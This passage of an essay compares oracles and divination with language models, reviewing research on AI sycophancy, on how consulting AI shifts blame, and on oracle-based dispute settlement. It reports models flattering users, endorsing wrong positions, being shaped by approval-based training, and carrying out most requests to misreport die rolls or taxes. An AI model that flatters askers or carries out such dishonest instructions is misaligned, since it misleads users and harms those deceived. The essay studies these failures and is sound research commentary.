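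An idealized version of this training shows how a slight preference can grow. Suppose that the trained model gives answer y with probability

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(β r(y))

where π₀(y) is the probability before this training, r(y) is the reward, and β measures how hard the training pushes toward high rewards. Let a(y) equal 1 if the answer endorses the asker's belief and 0 if it does not. As β increases, the share of endorsing answers, E[a], changes at the rate

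dE[a]/dβ = Cov(a, r)

Endorsement therefore becomes more common whenever endorsing answers tend to earn higher rewards, even if nobody meant to reward agreement. For example, if half of the answers endorse the asker at first, and βr is 1 higher for these than for the rest, their share rises to 73 percent. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) credit Itai Shapira, Gerdus Benade and Ariel Procaccia with formally showing that training amplifies sycophancy through such a covariance between endorsement and reward.

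Training on approval may not be the only cause of sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) suggests that a model may also interpret a stated theory as a request to verify it, or continue the asker's story because a consistent continuation is more probable. These explanations would call for different remedies, but all predict that the asker's wording will affect the answer.

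### Which cues a model responds to

Dubois and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested how a prompt's wording affects sycophancy. They wrote 40 debatable yes-or-no questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and turned each into ten other versions. Some stated the claim, some began with "I believe" or "I am convinced", and some attributed the belief to "the user". Each also had a negative form. Three models (GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) answered every version ten times, and two models scored the answers for sycophancy from 0 to 15.

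Answers to plain questions scored close to zero for sycophancy. Scores were higher for statements, higher still for beliefs, and slightly higher again for convictions. Answers contained more agreement and flattery when a claim was written in the first person than when the same claim was attributed to "the user".

Questions scored near zero partly because they contain no view to agree with. The increase from statements to convictions is better evidence that the asker shapes the answer, because the claim stays the same and only the asker's certainty changes. Most scores were low, though, with a median of 1 and a maximum of 11. Dubois and colleagues also found that having models rephrase the asker's claim as a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling them not to be sycophantic.

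*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that simply stating an opinion drives sycophancy, while the asker's claimed expertise hardly matters. Batista and Griffiths report that, in the same research, models from seven families agreed with a stated wrong opinion 63.7 percent of the time on average. The tone of a prompt can also affect the answer. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model that went along with opposing stances in a casual, friendly setting agreed only 5 percent of the time under a neutral prompt, and 2 percent when told to give an expert's honest assessment.

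An invented example, not taken from these experiments, shows how many cues an ordinary message can contain. An employee sends a client a report containing an error. A colleague points out the error in a team meeting, and the employee stops sharing drafts with him. The table shows two ways the employee might describe this to a model, with the cues in italics.

| Part of the message | Employee who feels wronged | Employee who feels guilty |
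|---|---|---|
| Opening | "*I'm convinced* he wanted to *humiliate* me." | "*I think I may have overreacted* to a colleague." |
| The error | "There was *one tiny slip* in my report." | "*I let a mistake get through* to our client." |
| The meeting | "He *attacked* me *in front of everyone*." | "He *brought it up* in our team meeting." |
| The drafts | "I've had to *protect myself* by keeping my drafts private." | "I've been *refusing* to show him my drafts." |
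| The request | "*I was right* to do that, *wasn't I?*" | "*Should I apologize?*" |

A model that follows these cues will tell the first employee to keep their distance and the second to apologize. Each will probably feel that an outsider has looked at the quarrel and agreed with them. The wording tests provide some evidence that such cues affect the answer, especially "I'm convinced", but they did not test loaded words such as "attacked" or "refusing" separately.

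Some of the difference would come from what the asker leaves out rather than from sycophancy. A model told only about a "tiny slip" has no information that the client nearly canceled the contract, and neither would an honest friend given the same account. An asker can mislead even an unbiased adviser by choosing what to mention, and a tendency to agree makes this worse. Adding a doubt gives the model another cue without removing the first ones. One prompt in *SyPS* (2026), which tests how sycophancy varies with wording, has the asker say that some people think the asker's view may be wrong. In the quarrel, this would give the model a hint against the asker, but it would still leave out the colleague's side.

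### How often models agree in practice

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured sycophancy in real conversations with the company's own models. People asked for personal guidance in about 38,000 of a million conversations sampled in March and April 2026. An automated classifier found sycophancy in 9 percent of these conversations overall, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality.

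The rate was also higher when people argued with the model (18 percent) than when they did not (9 percent). Arguing until the model gives in resembles going back to a diviner for a better verdict. However, the classifier counted failing to hold a position under challenge as sycophancy, so conversations with a challenge could be labeled sycophantic for one more reason. Anthropic then trained its next models on invented relationship problems based on the ways people push back. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance, although other changes to the model may have contributed.

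Models did much worse in the first part of *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a separate study from *LLMs as Oracles*. The study used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are to blame for a quarrel, all by people the community had judged to be in the wrong. Eleven models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases on average. In one example that The Decoder describes, someone had left their trash hanging on a tree because the park had no trash cans. The top human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their trash home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

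The two rates are not directly comparable. Cheng and colleagues tested older models on cases selected because agreeing was likely to be a mistake, whereas Anthropic's sample includes many requests that involve no conflict. Dubois and colleagues also found GPT-4o more sycophantic than the newer GPT-5. Sycophancy seems to be weakening, at least in some models, so the prediction should hold more strongly for some products than for others.

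### What agreement does to people in a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025, preprint) then tested how such answers affect the people who receive them. In the most realistic of their three experiments, 800 Americans each recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers told one version to treat the person's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the approving version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right than those who talked to the other version. Their willingness to apologize, improve the situation or change their own behavior was 0.49 points lower.

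The other two experiments, with 1,605 participants in total, asked people to imagine themselves in one of four quarrels and read a single reply, either approving or disapproving. The effects were larger. Ratings of being in the right differed by 2.04 and 1.53 points, and willingness to repair the relationship by 1.45 and 1.03. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the quarrel. In an exploratory analysis, 75 percent of the messages written after a disapproving reply contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50 percent after an approving one.

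The experiments compared a model that approved with one that disapproved, so they do not show how much approval alone changed people's minds. Some of the difference may come from people who felt criticized and became less sure of themselves. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The instructions also fixed the model's verdict in advance, so the experiments test what happens after a model sides with someone. The evidence that the asker's own wording produces the agreement comes from the tests on models.

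A result from one of the imagined-quarrel experiments fits the idea of apparent outside confirmation especially well. Half of the participants believed that a person had written the reply, and half that an AI had. They trusted the supposed human more, but the label made no significant difference to how much the reply affected their judgment of the quarrel. Approval made participants surer that they were right and less willing to make amends, and this effect was stronger among those who saw the source as objective. The team measured this impression and did not assign it at random, so people who liked the verdict may have been more inclined to call its source objective. But participants described the approving model as fair or unbiased about as often as the disapproving one, which suggests that they did not notice it was taking their side.

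People also rated the approving replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality and said they would be more likely to use the model again. If companies train models on ratings like these, replies that agree with the user will tend to get higher rewards.

### Becoming surer without learning anything

These experiments cannot show whether people moved away from the truth, because it is hard to say who was right in a private quarrel. Batista and Griffiths used a puzzle with a known answer. They told 557 participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to be correct. After the first round, a chatbot running GPT-5.1 supplied the sequences.

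Many people's first guess is too narrow, for example "even numbers that go up by two". Suppose this narrow rule allows 10 sequences and the true rule allows 100. The sequence 8, 10, 12 then has a 1 in 10 chance of coming up under the narrow rule and a 1 in 100 chance under the true one, so each such sequence should multiply the odds in favor of the narrow rule by 10. This reasoning is correct if the source draws its examples from the true rule, but not if it picks them because they fit the guess.

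Batista and Griffiths state this in general terms. Let h be a possible rule, d₀ the first example and d₁ the next one. A rational person updates by

p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) · p(h | d₀)

An unbiased source draws d₁ from the true process, and with enough examples the person converges on the truth if it is among the rules being considered. A sycophantic source draws d₁ from p(d | h*), where h* is the person's own guess. Batista and Griffiths prove that the probability of each rule, averaged over many such people, then stays exactly what it was after the first example. Yet each person becomes surer of their own guess. The false belief that the examples are independent of what one said is enough to cause this, even without wishful thinking.

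| How the chatbot chose its sequences | Found the rule | Average change in certainty |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers, ignoring the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instruction about the choice | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People using the ordinary chatbot found the rule about as rarely as those using the one told to confirm their guesses. With a fifth version, told to make participants feel intelligent but given no instruction about sequences, 11.8 percent found the rule. The choice of examples may therefore matter more than compliments. More people dropped out before the final rating in the random group (16 percent) than in the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed (2 percent), but the difference is too small to explain a fivefold gap in discovery. The puzzle is abstract and nobody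 had a stake in the answer, so the size of the effect may not carry over to questions about a marriage or a political belief. Batista and Griffiths cite a 2025 study by Steve Rathje and colleagues, which found that brief conversations with sycophantic AI made people's political attitudes more extreme and more certain.

The random sequences didn't depend on the participant's guess, just as the fall of a cast lot doesn't depend on the asker's hints or flattery. Unlike a lot, the sequences carried information, because they all followed the true rule. A language model may have useful information and still select from it to suit the asker.

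### Using an oracle to find out what one wants

Drawing lots provides no information about a choice, but this does no harm if the asker only wants to discover a preference. The Danish poet Piet Hein recommended tossing a coin over a hard choice because, while it is in the air, you suddenly know what you are hoping for. Struck's account of Greek divination as a way to voice what people already know also applies to these askers, who consult in order to get their own view back.

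A coin toss can reveal a hidden wish because the wish doesn't affect the result. Half the time the result goes against the wish, and the asker's disappointment exposes it. If a language model's answer follows a wish implied by the question, the asker will be disappointed less often and will also get reasons to be satisfied. An asker with no real preference may even acquire one from a persuasive answer and believe they had it all along.

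AI-assisted tarot combines a random draw with an interpretation that the asker influences. Prock, Epstein and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretive Cultures*, interviewed tarot practitioners who draw cards at random and ask a system such as ChatGPT to interpret them. The question has no effect on which cards are drawn, and many practitioners find the result believable because they did not choose it. The interpretation, however, depends on the question the asker types and sometimes on what the system has stored from earlier conversations.

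Participants used AI to work through self-doubt, find other perspectives on a reading and speed up the practice. The model is more useful for self-discovery when it offers readings that askers can accept, reject or reshape than when it settles on one meaning, because askers can learn about themselves from rejecting a reading, as they can from disliking the result of a coin toss. Prock and colleagues therefore recommend systems that preserve the ambiguity of the cards and let users interpret them.

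In *Re-Tell the Fortune so I Can Believe It*, Ling, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a less reflective use in China. They interviewed 22 people who use AI for fortune-telling and collected 1,842 posts from online communities over three weeks. Users often repeated a query with slight changes until the result matched their expectations, then shared it with others, who could reinforce the interpretation. People who repeat a question can learn what they want by noticing which answer made them stop, but they are misled if they forget the rejected answers and treat the last one as a forecast.

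How much this matters depends on what people do with the answer. In Ling and colleagues' study, people who wanted entertainment or comfort accepted AI fortune-telling most readily, while those facing major decisions were more cautious and often treated the predictions as one consideration among several. Both studies rely heavily on users' own accounts, and people who mistake their own wish for outside advice may be unable to report the mistake.

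## How consulting an oracle or a model shifts blame

People who face a major decision may consult a source partly so that they can say they followed its advice if the decision goes badly. Suppose a manager asks a language model which of two warehouses to close, follows its answer, and loses the company's best customer. The manager's order and the model's answer both contributed to the loss. How responsible she feels and whom the staff and owners blame are separate questions, and legal liability depends on contracts and courts. Consulting the model may change one of these without changing the others. For example, she may feel less guilty while the staff blame her as much as ever, or her colleagues may excuse her while a court does not.

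People often assign blame that doesn't match the cause of a harm, even when they haven't consulted an oracle or a model. Boyer (2022), in *Why we blame victims, accuse witches, invent taboos, and invoke spirits*, treats explanations of misfortune as strategic responses and notes that people in modern societies often blame the victims of accidents and assaults. Such explanations provide little information about what caused the harm, but they affect who has to answer for it, so people have reason to care which one is accepted.

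### How divination moves blame

In George Park's 1963 example of the house site, a man's relatives may resent him for moving away from them. As Hong summarizes the argument, the diviner approves a change in the group that would be hard to approve in any other way. The man still causes the move, since he asked the question and he builds the house, but his relatives have less reason to hold it against him, whether or not he feels guilty. This works only if they accept that a diviner may choose a house site. Relatives who thought he shouldn't have asked would resent him for that too.

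A consultation can also protect people from blame for making an accusation. Hong quotes a description of the Shona of Zimbabwe, where a senior man may collect a piece of cloth or a string of beads from every woman in the village and send them to a diviner. The diviner returns only the item belonging to the woman he finds guilty of causing an illness or death. She identifies it as her own, so no neighbor has to name her. She may demand a second diviner, but if he also finds her guilty, her husband sends her back to her family and asks to dissolve the marriage, which is close to a legal penalty.

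According to Hong and Henrich, the Turkana of Kenya blame a leader for a failed raid if he ignored a divination. Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, attribute half of adult male deaths in one Turkana area to cattle raiding, so a leader who ignores the diviner risks his men's lives as well as his reputation. Obeying the diviner protects him from blame only if the Turkana are less harsh on leaders who obey and lose, and Hong and Henrich don't say whether they are.

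In 7 BCE, Emperor Cheng of China's Han dynasty received a report that Mars had halted in Scorpius. In the astrology of the time, this meant that the chief minister would fall from power or the emperor would die. The emperor held his chancellor, Zhai Fangjin, responsible and forced him to kill himself. According to The World of Chinese (2020), the charge was that Zhai had mismanaged the state, and the emperor died less than a month later. Chang and Huang (1990), in *Politics Under the Influence of Astronomy in Ancient China*, calculated that Mars was nowhere near Scorpius at the time and concluded that somebody invented the sighting for political ends.

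Park's diviner makes a choice look less like anyone's doing, but with the Han omen all the blame fell on one man. The omen could be read as a threat to either of two people, and one of them, the ruler, had the power to choose the reading. Chinese writers knew that a ruler could use the sign in this way. In an older story, which The World of Chinese calls essentially a fable, Lord Jing sees Mars in the same place and refuses to pass the misfortune on to his minister. Mars moves away that night.

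Boyer, in *"Following the science" is a dangerous illusion*, argues that modern politicians use "the science" as leaders have used diviners, to shift responsibility, avoid conflict and make a decision look inevitable. He objects that science is a human process of debate and judgment, and cannot give verdicts as an oracle does. The comparison is persuasive for only some decisions. Epidemiologists can estimate how many infections a school closure would prevent, but they cannot determine how many lost school days preventing an infection is worth. A minister who relies on a good estimate that later proves wrong has a fair excuse, but one who says the science required the closure is using that excuse for a judgment the minister made.

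If people consult oracles partly to avoid blame, they should consult them most for decisions that others might hold against them. Webb Keane and Scott Shapiro, in The Spectator's *Deus ex machina* (2023), report that traditionalists on the Indonesian island of Sumba use divination for moral and political troubles but not for ordinary farming questions. This fits the prediction, but Sumbanese farmers may have better ways to answer questions about crops. Farmers elsewhere do use divination to decide where to plant.

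### When following costs less than being right

The Turkana case suggests a prediction about language models: people will follow a model partly because being wrong with it costs them less than being wrong against it. A person who wanted only to avoid blame would follow the model when

P(error if following) × blame if following < P(error if overriding) × blame if overriding

The numbers in this table are invented to illustrate the rule.

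| | Follow the model | Override the model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of error | 20% | 15% |
| Blame for an error | 3 | 5 |
| Expected blame | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The person follows the model even though their own judgment is more accurate. With these amounts of blame, they would keep following it until its error rate reached 25 percent.

The bias looks larger when we count only the cases where the person and the model disagree, which are the only ones where the choice matters. On a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is then wrong. If q is the probability that the model is wrong in such a case, following it brings less expected blame when 3q < 5(1 − q), or q < 5/8. Someone who cared only about avoiding blame would therefore follow the model even if it were wrong in 62 percent of their disagreements.

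Most people also care about the harm itself. Suppose any error costs the person a further amount H, in money or regret, whether they followed the model or not. In the example from the table, following is then better only if

0.20 × (H + 3) < 0.15 × (H + 5)

which is true when H is less than 3. The pull toward the model should therefore be strongest when somebody else bears the harm and the decision-maker bears only the blame. A loan officer fits this description better than a patient choosing a treatment.

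The prediction also requires other people to know what the model recommended. A person alone with a chatbot can keep its advice private and produce it later if they need an excuse, but software at work may record every recommendation, so a supervisor can see who rejected one. Those other people must also accept the model as a proper source for the decision. A son who tells his mother that ChatGPT advised him to move to another city is unlikely to get the benefit Park described.

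The prediction fails if observers blame people at least as much for following a model's wrong answer as for overriding a right one. It also fails if people follow a model no more often when others can blame them for the result than when nobody can.

### Delegating a lie

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied how people behave when a machine can carry out a dishonest act for them. In their first experiment, 597 participants saw the results of ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, while the others had a machine report them and differed in how they instructed it.

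| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported each roll themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Participants were less honest when the lie was less explicit. To cheat by setting rules, they had to specify, for instance, that the machine should report a two as a six. With the dial, they could ask for profit and leave the method to the machine. Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to people's reluctance to see themselves, or be seen, as dishonest.

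Some participants may not have thought of the dial in those terms. A person who chose a middle setting out of the seven may have considered it a reasonable compromise. Changing the labels so that the dial mentioned only how far to prioritize profit did not change the results. But both versions let someone cheat without ever thinking "I am going to lie", which may be why they produced so much cheating.

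A second experiment, with 801 participants, let people choose whether to delegate. Köbis and colleagues expected more people to delegate when they could give vague instructions, but about half delegated under every method of giving instructions. Those who delegated cheated about as much as in the first experiment. So people took advantage of vague instructions when they had them, but did not delegate more often to get them. This counts somewhat against the idea that people turn to machines to avoid responsibility.

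In the experiment most relevant to language models, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary words for a human agent and for a machine. By the writers' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating. The experiment found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. Zoe Rahwan, one of the researchers, says AI creates "a convenient moral distance between people and their actions", but in this experiment a human assistant seems to have provided about as much distance. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's public summary, mentions some evidence of a difference when the researchers consider this task together with one about tax evasion.

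The agents themselves differed much more. GPT-4 carried out 93 percent of the fully dishonest requests in the die-roll task, while human agents carried out 42 percent, even though they could earn a bonus for complying. In the tax task, the figures were 61 and 26 percent. When a human assistant refuses, the person giving the order has to confront what they asked for, which they can avoid when a machine complies. Köbis and colleagues found similar compliance in GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions reduced compliance the most. Newer models may refuse more often.

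These experiments suggest that people feel less responsible for an act when they can leave its details to someone or something else. But the participants told a machine what to do, whereas someone who consults a model receives an answer and then acts on it. The experiments do not show that following a model's advice eases guilt, or that other people excuse those who follow it.

### How observers judge doctors who use AI

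People may be lenient toward those who delegate to machines. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Till Feier, Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment in which decision-makers escaped punishment more easily after delegating a task to a machine than after delegating it to another person.

Some of the most direct evidence about blame for people who take a model's advice concerns doctors. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer had 2,000 American adults read about a physician whose patient came to harm. An AI system had recommended either standard or unusual care, and the physician had either accepted or rejected its advice. When the system recommended standard care, participants judged physicians who accepted the advice more favorably than those who rejected it. When it recommended unusual care, physicians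 who rejected the advice and gave standard care gained no similar advantage. Participants apparently gave credit both for following the system and for following medical custom.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 participants to act as jurors in a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The radiologist's mistake stayed the same, but the AI system's finding varied. When the AI had also missed the brain bleed, about half of the participants sided with the patient. When it had detected the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed, nearly three quarters did. The lung cancer case showed a smaller difference in the same direction.

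This supports the prediction, but the protection does not come from the model's agreement. Radiologists were blamed more when they overrode a correct AI system, while those whose system had made the same mistake were not reliably blamed less than those who had used no AI. For the Turkana, Hong and Henrich report only a parallel to the first finding, that people blame the leader who ignored the warning.

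The result also suggests that fear of blame will push doctors to follow some recommendations more than others. A radiologist who doubts an alarm can accept it and risk ordering an unnecessary scan, or reject it and risk missing a disease that the system is on record as having flagged. Since patients are much more likely to sue over a missed disease, accepting the alarm is safer for the radiologist. But if the system finds nothing and the radiologist suspects a tumor, deferring to the system could still lead to a lost lawsuit. The simple calculation leaves out this difference because it assigns one amount of blame to every error made by following the system and another to every error made by overriding it.

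Bernstein and colleagues also found that participants tended to be more lenient toward the radiologist when they learned how often the system made mistakes. It is easier to forgive someone for ignoring an alarm if the system often raises false ones. If actual jurors react the same way, publishing a system's error rates would give doctors more freedom to disagree with it. However, the participants read short descriptions and did not hear expert witnesses or deliberate with other jurors.

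Other experiments, by contrast, show that using AI can hurt a person's reputation before anything has gone wrong. Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a Social Evaluation Penalty for Using AI*, found that observers judged employees who used AI to be lazier and less competent than those who got other help or none. The penalty shrank when AI was clearly useful for the task. In a study by Haiyang Yang, Tinglong Dai and colleagues (2025), *Peer Perceptions of Clinicians Using Generative AI in Medical Decision-Making*, 276 clinicians rated a physician's skill lower if the physician relied mainly on generative AI. The penalty was smaller if the physician used it to check a decision.

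These results concern the decision to consult a model, whereas the jury experiments concern what a person does after the model answers. The same physician may lose others' respect by asking a model and face more blame for ignoring its answer, in which case the safest course is not to ask, or to ask secretly. Physicians lose that option when a hospital installs a system that reads every scan. Custom probably matters too. A Turkana leader gives no offense by consulting a diviner, and a doctor may give less offense by consulting AI as more doctors do so.

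The findings may not carry over to managers and judges. People may expect a judge to weigh a case in person and fault one who relies on a model, even when the ruling is sound. The experiments on doctors also measure how observers react, not whether doctors follow AI because they anticipate those reactions. To test that, researchers could have radiologists read the same scans with the same system and tell half of them that a review panel will see every disagreement. If fear of blame makes radiologists defer, that half will accept more of the system's false alarms than the other half.

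### The moral crumple zone

In all of these experiments, a human can still be blamed. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), argues that this often suits the organizations that build and run automated systems. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the technology and its makers.

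One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room suggested that it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misjudged the situation and made it worse. They had in effect followed a wrong answer from the machine, but early accounts still concentrated on their errors.

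A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows how blame and legal liability can be divided. An Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The car's software had detected her but did not correctly predict her path. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators criticized both Vasquez's inattention and Uber's weak safety practices. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family, but prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. They charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

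Vasquez's own conduct contributed to the death, so this is not a pure case of scapegoating. Experiments can separate human error from machine error more cleanly. In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine and colleagues (2020) gave participants descriptions of crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car. When only one of them made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the human more than the machine.

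The moral crumple zone complicates the prediction because it suggests that following a machine may give people little protection from blame. The prediction can still hold, because a human can absorb most of the blame for a system's failure and still be blamed less for following the system than for overriding it. In the invented example, the person gets 3 units of blame for following a wrong model and 5 for overriding a correct one. The person's choice would be the same whether the company that built the model got 1 unit or 10. The prediction is doubtful only if following a wrong system brings the operator as much blame as overriding a correct one. That could happen if the operator's whole job is to catch the system's errors, as it was for Vasquez and as it is for reviewers who approve a model's outputs.

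### An airline that blamed its chatbot

Organizations can also try to pass blame to the machine. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's actual policy did not allow such claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay. Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

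In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information given by its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held the airline responsible for all information on its website, whether from an ordinary page or a chatbot. It found negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

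The company remained liable for the wrong answer its chatbot gave. The chatbot may not have been a language model, but the ruling does not depend on how it worked. A small-claims ruling does not bind other courts, and a company that relies on somebody else's model may be in a different legal position from one that puts a chatbot on its own website.

Air Canada also tried to put some of the responsibility on Moffatt. The chatbot's answer had included a link to a page with the correct policy, and the airline said he could have read it. The tribunal did not fault him for following the chatbot without checking, saying he had no reason to think one part of the website was more accurate than another. A customer in this situation can apparently defer at little legal risk, but a radiologist whose job includes checking the machine cannot count on the same excuse.

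## How oracles settle disputes and whether language models can

The tribunal could end Jake Moffatt's dispute with Air Canada because the law obliged the airline to pay. Many oracles have no court to enforce their verdicts, so a quarrel ends only if the losing side would rather accept the verdict than keep fighting.

A source is more likely to settle a dispute under four conditions. First, both sides accept it before they know its answer, because someone who accepts it only after winning has conceded nothing. Second, neither side controls it. Ostensive detachment helps the loser believe that the winner did not write the verdict. Third, the verdict is public, so neighbors and relatives know which side others will support. Mercier and Boyer argue that people use divination and ordeals partly to recruit such support, and a loser without allies has little reason to go on fighting. Fourth, asking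 again is difficult or limited, so the loser can't keep consulting the source until the answer changes.

A procedure that meets all four conditions can end a dispute and still blame the wrong person.

### Ndembu, Shona and Athenian procedures

Among the Ndembu, relatives take a case of illness or death to a diviner who lives some distance away. In *Revelation and Divination in Ndembu Ritual* (1975), Victor Turner describes how the diviner shakes a basket of small objects, each with several possible meanings, and reads the ones that come to the top. He also questions the relatives, who may give false answers to test him. By trying out statements and watching how they respond, he works out who is related to whom and who resents whom. According to Turner, he then reaches a decision that matches what most of the clients think.

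Clients find this verdict easy to accept because it depends on them. The séance can bring out a shared suspicion that nobody dared to voice. But if most relatives already suspect an unpopular cousin, the basket will probably confirm their suspicion, whether or not the cousin did anything.

Hong describes a Shona diviner who names a guilty woman by returning the token she sent. This diviner is further removed from the group, and if he does not know whose token is whose, he cannot favor anyone. The accused woman has the right to appeal to a second diviner, but she cannot keep appealing indefinitely.

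The value of her appeal depends on what the second diviner knows. Suppose ten women sent tokens and each diviner picks one at random. If the second diviner receives all ten tokens and has not heard the first verdict, he will pick the same woman one time in ten. If he answers a yes-or-no question about her alone, a random answer will uphold the verdict half the time. If a messenger tells him whom the first diviner named, he may simply agree.

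Athens went furthest in keeping an oracle ignorant. In 352/1 BCE the Athenians were debating whether to lease out parts of the sacred land at Eleusis and spend the rent on the sanctuary, or leave the land uncultivated. It belonged to the goddesses Demeter and Kore. A marble inscription, IG II² 204, preserves the decree that sent the question to Apollo's oracle at Delphi.

The decree required the secretary of the Council to write the two options on two identical sheets of tin. In front of the assembled people, the chairman was to roll up each sheet, tie it with wool and put it in a bronze jug. He shook the jug, drew out the sheets one at a time, and put the first in a gold jug and the second in a silver one. An official closed both with the public seal, and any Athenian who wished could add a seal of his own. The treasurers took the jugs up to the Acropolis. Three elected envoys went to Delphi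 and asked the god only whether the Athenians should follow the writing in the gold jug or the silver one. When they returned, officials opened the jugs before the people and read out the result.

Bribing the priestess would have been useless because nobody knew which jug to pay her to name. The Athenians had voted for the procedure in advance, the draw and the opening were public, and consulting her again would have required another vote and another journey. Because she didn't know which jug was which either, her knowledge of Eleusis could not improve her answer, so unless a god guided her, the procedure was equivalent to a coin toss.

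It also bound only those who had agreed to it. Athens had a separate dispute with neighboring Megara over the boundary of the sacred land, and the Megarians took no part in the vote or the wording. The Athenian historian Philochorus reports that Athens sent an army to Megara before the two sides fixed the boundary. He adds that the god preferred the land to be left uncultivated.

### Leeson's arguments for oracles and ordeals

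In *Oracles* (2014), the economist Peter Leeson argues that even a random verdict can be useful. He applies this to the Zande poison oracle and to petty grudges between neighbors, which a court could not usefully handle. Each neighbor can press the quarrel or give way, and both do worst if neither gives way. The payoffs in this table are invented, and neighbor A's is listed first in each cell.

| | B presses | B gives way |
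|---|---|---|
| A presses | −2, −2 | 4, 0 |
| A gives way | 0, 4 | 2, 2 |

If the neighbors cannot coordinate, the balanced outcome is for each to press half the time. They then clash in a quarter of their quarrels and average 1 point each. If both instead follow an oracle that picks one of them at random to give way, they never clash and average 2 points each. Neither gains by disobeying if the other obeys. The one picked to give way gets 0 by doing so and −2 by pressing, while the other gets 4 by pressing and 2 by giving way. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium. It works even if nobody thinks the oracle knows anything, as long as each neighbor expects the other to follow the verdict.

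The Zande custom fits this account in one respect. Evans-Pritchard describes how a sick man's family uses poison to identify a witch, then has a messenger lay the wing of the poisoned fowl in front of the accused. The accused politely blows water over it and says that if he has harmed anyone, he did not know it. He gives up little by doing this, and it gives both households a way to stay on good terms.

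But the sick man's side chooses which names to put to the poison, and it chooses people it believes to be hostile. The verdict is then a random pick from one side's list of enemies, and the accused hears about it afterward. Leeson's model assumes that both neighbors face the same risk, but Azande commoners did not put the names of princes to the oracle, so princes faced none from them.

Leeson makes a bolder claim in *Ordeals* (2012), that medieval trials by hot iron often reached the right verdict. The accused carried a heated iron for a few paces, and a priest bandaged the hand and inspected it three days later. A festering wound meant guilt. Leeson argues that, among people who believed God would protect the innocent, the guilty expected to be burned and preferred to confess or settle, while the innocent expected to pass and accepted the trial. A priest who understood this could assume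 that anyone willing to pick up the iron was innocent, and could secretly let it cool.

Let C be the cost of failing the ordeal, S the smaller cost of confessing or settling, and q the accused's own estimate of the chance of failing. The accused takes the ordeal when

qC < S

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the penalty is C = 10 for failing the ordeal and S = 4 for confessing. A guilty believer who puts the chance of failing, q, at 90 percent expects a penalty of 9 from the ordeal, so they confess. An innocent believer who puts it at 10 percent expects a penalty of 1, so they pick up the iron.

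Leeson's main evidence is a register from Várad in Hungary, covering 1208 to 1235. Of 208 people who carried the iron, 130 passed, which is hard to explain if the iron was red-hot. But these figures weaken the argument, because a guilty skeptic who had watched these trials would put q at about 37.5 percent, the actual failure rate, and with the costs above would take the ordeal too. The sorting therefore works only if people keep believing in God's judgment after seeing most of the accused go free.

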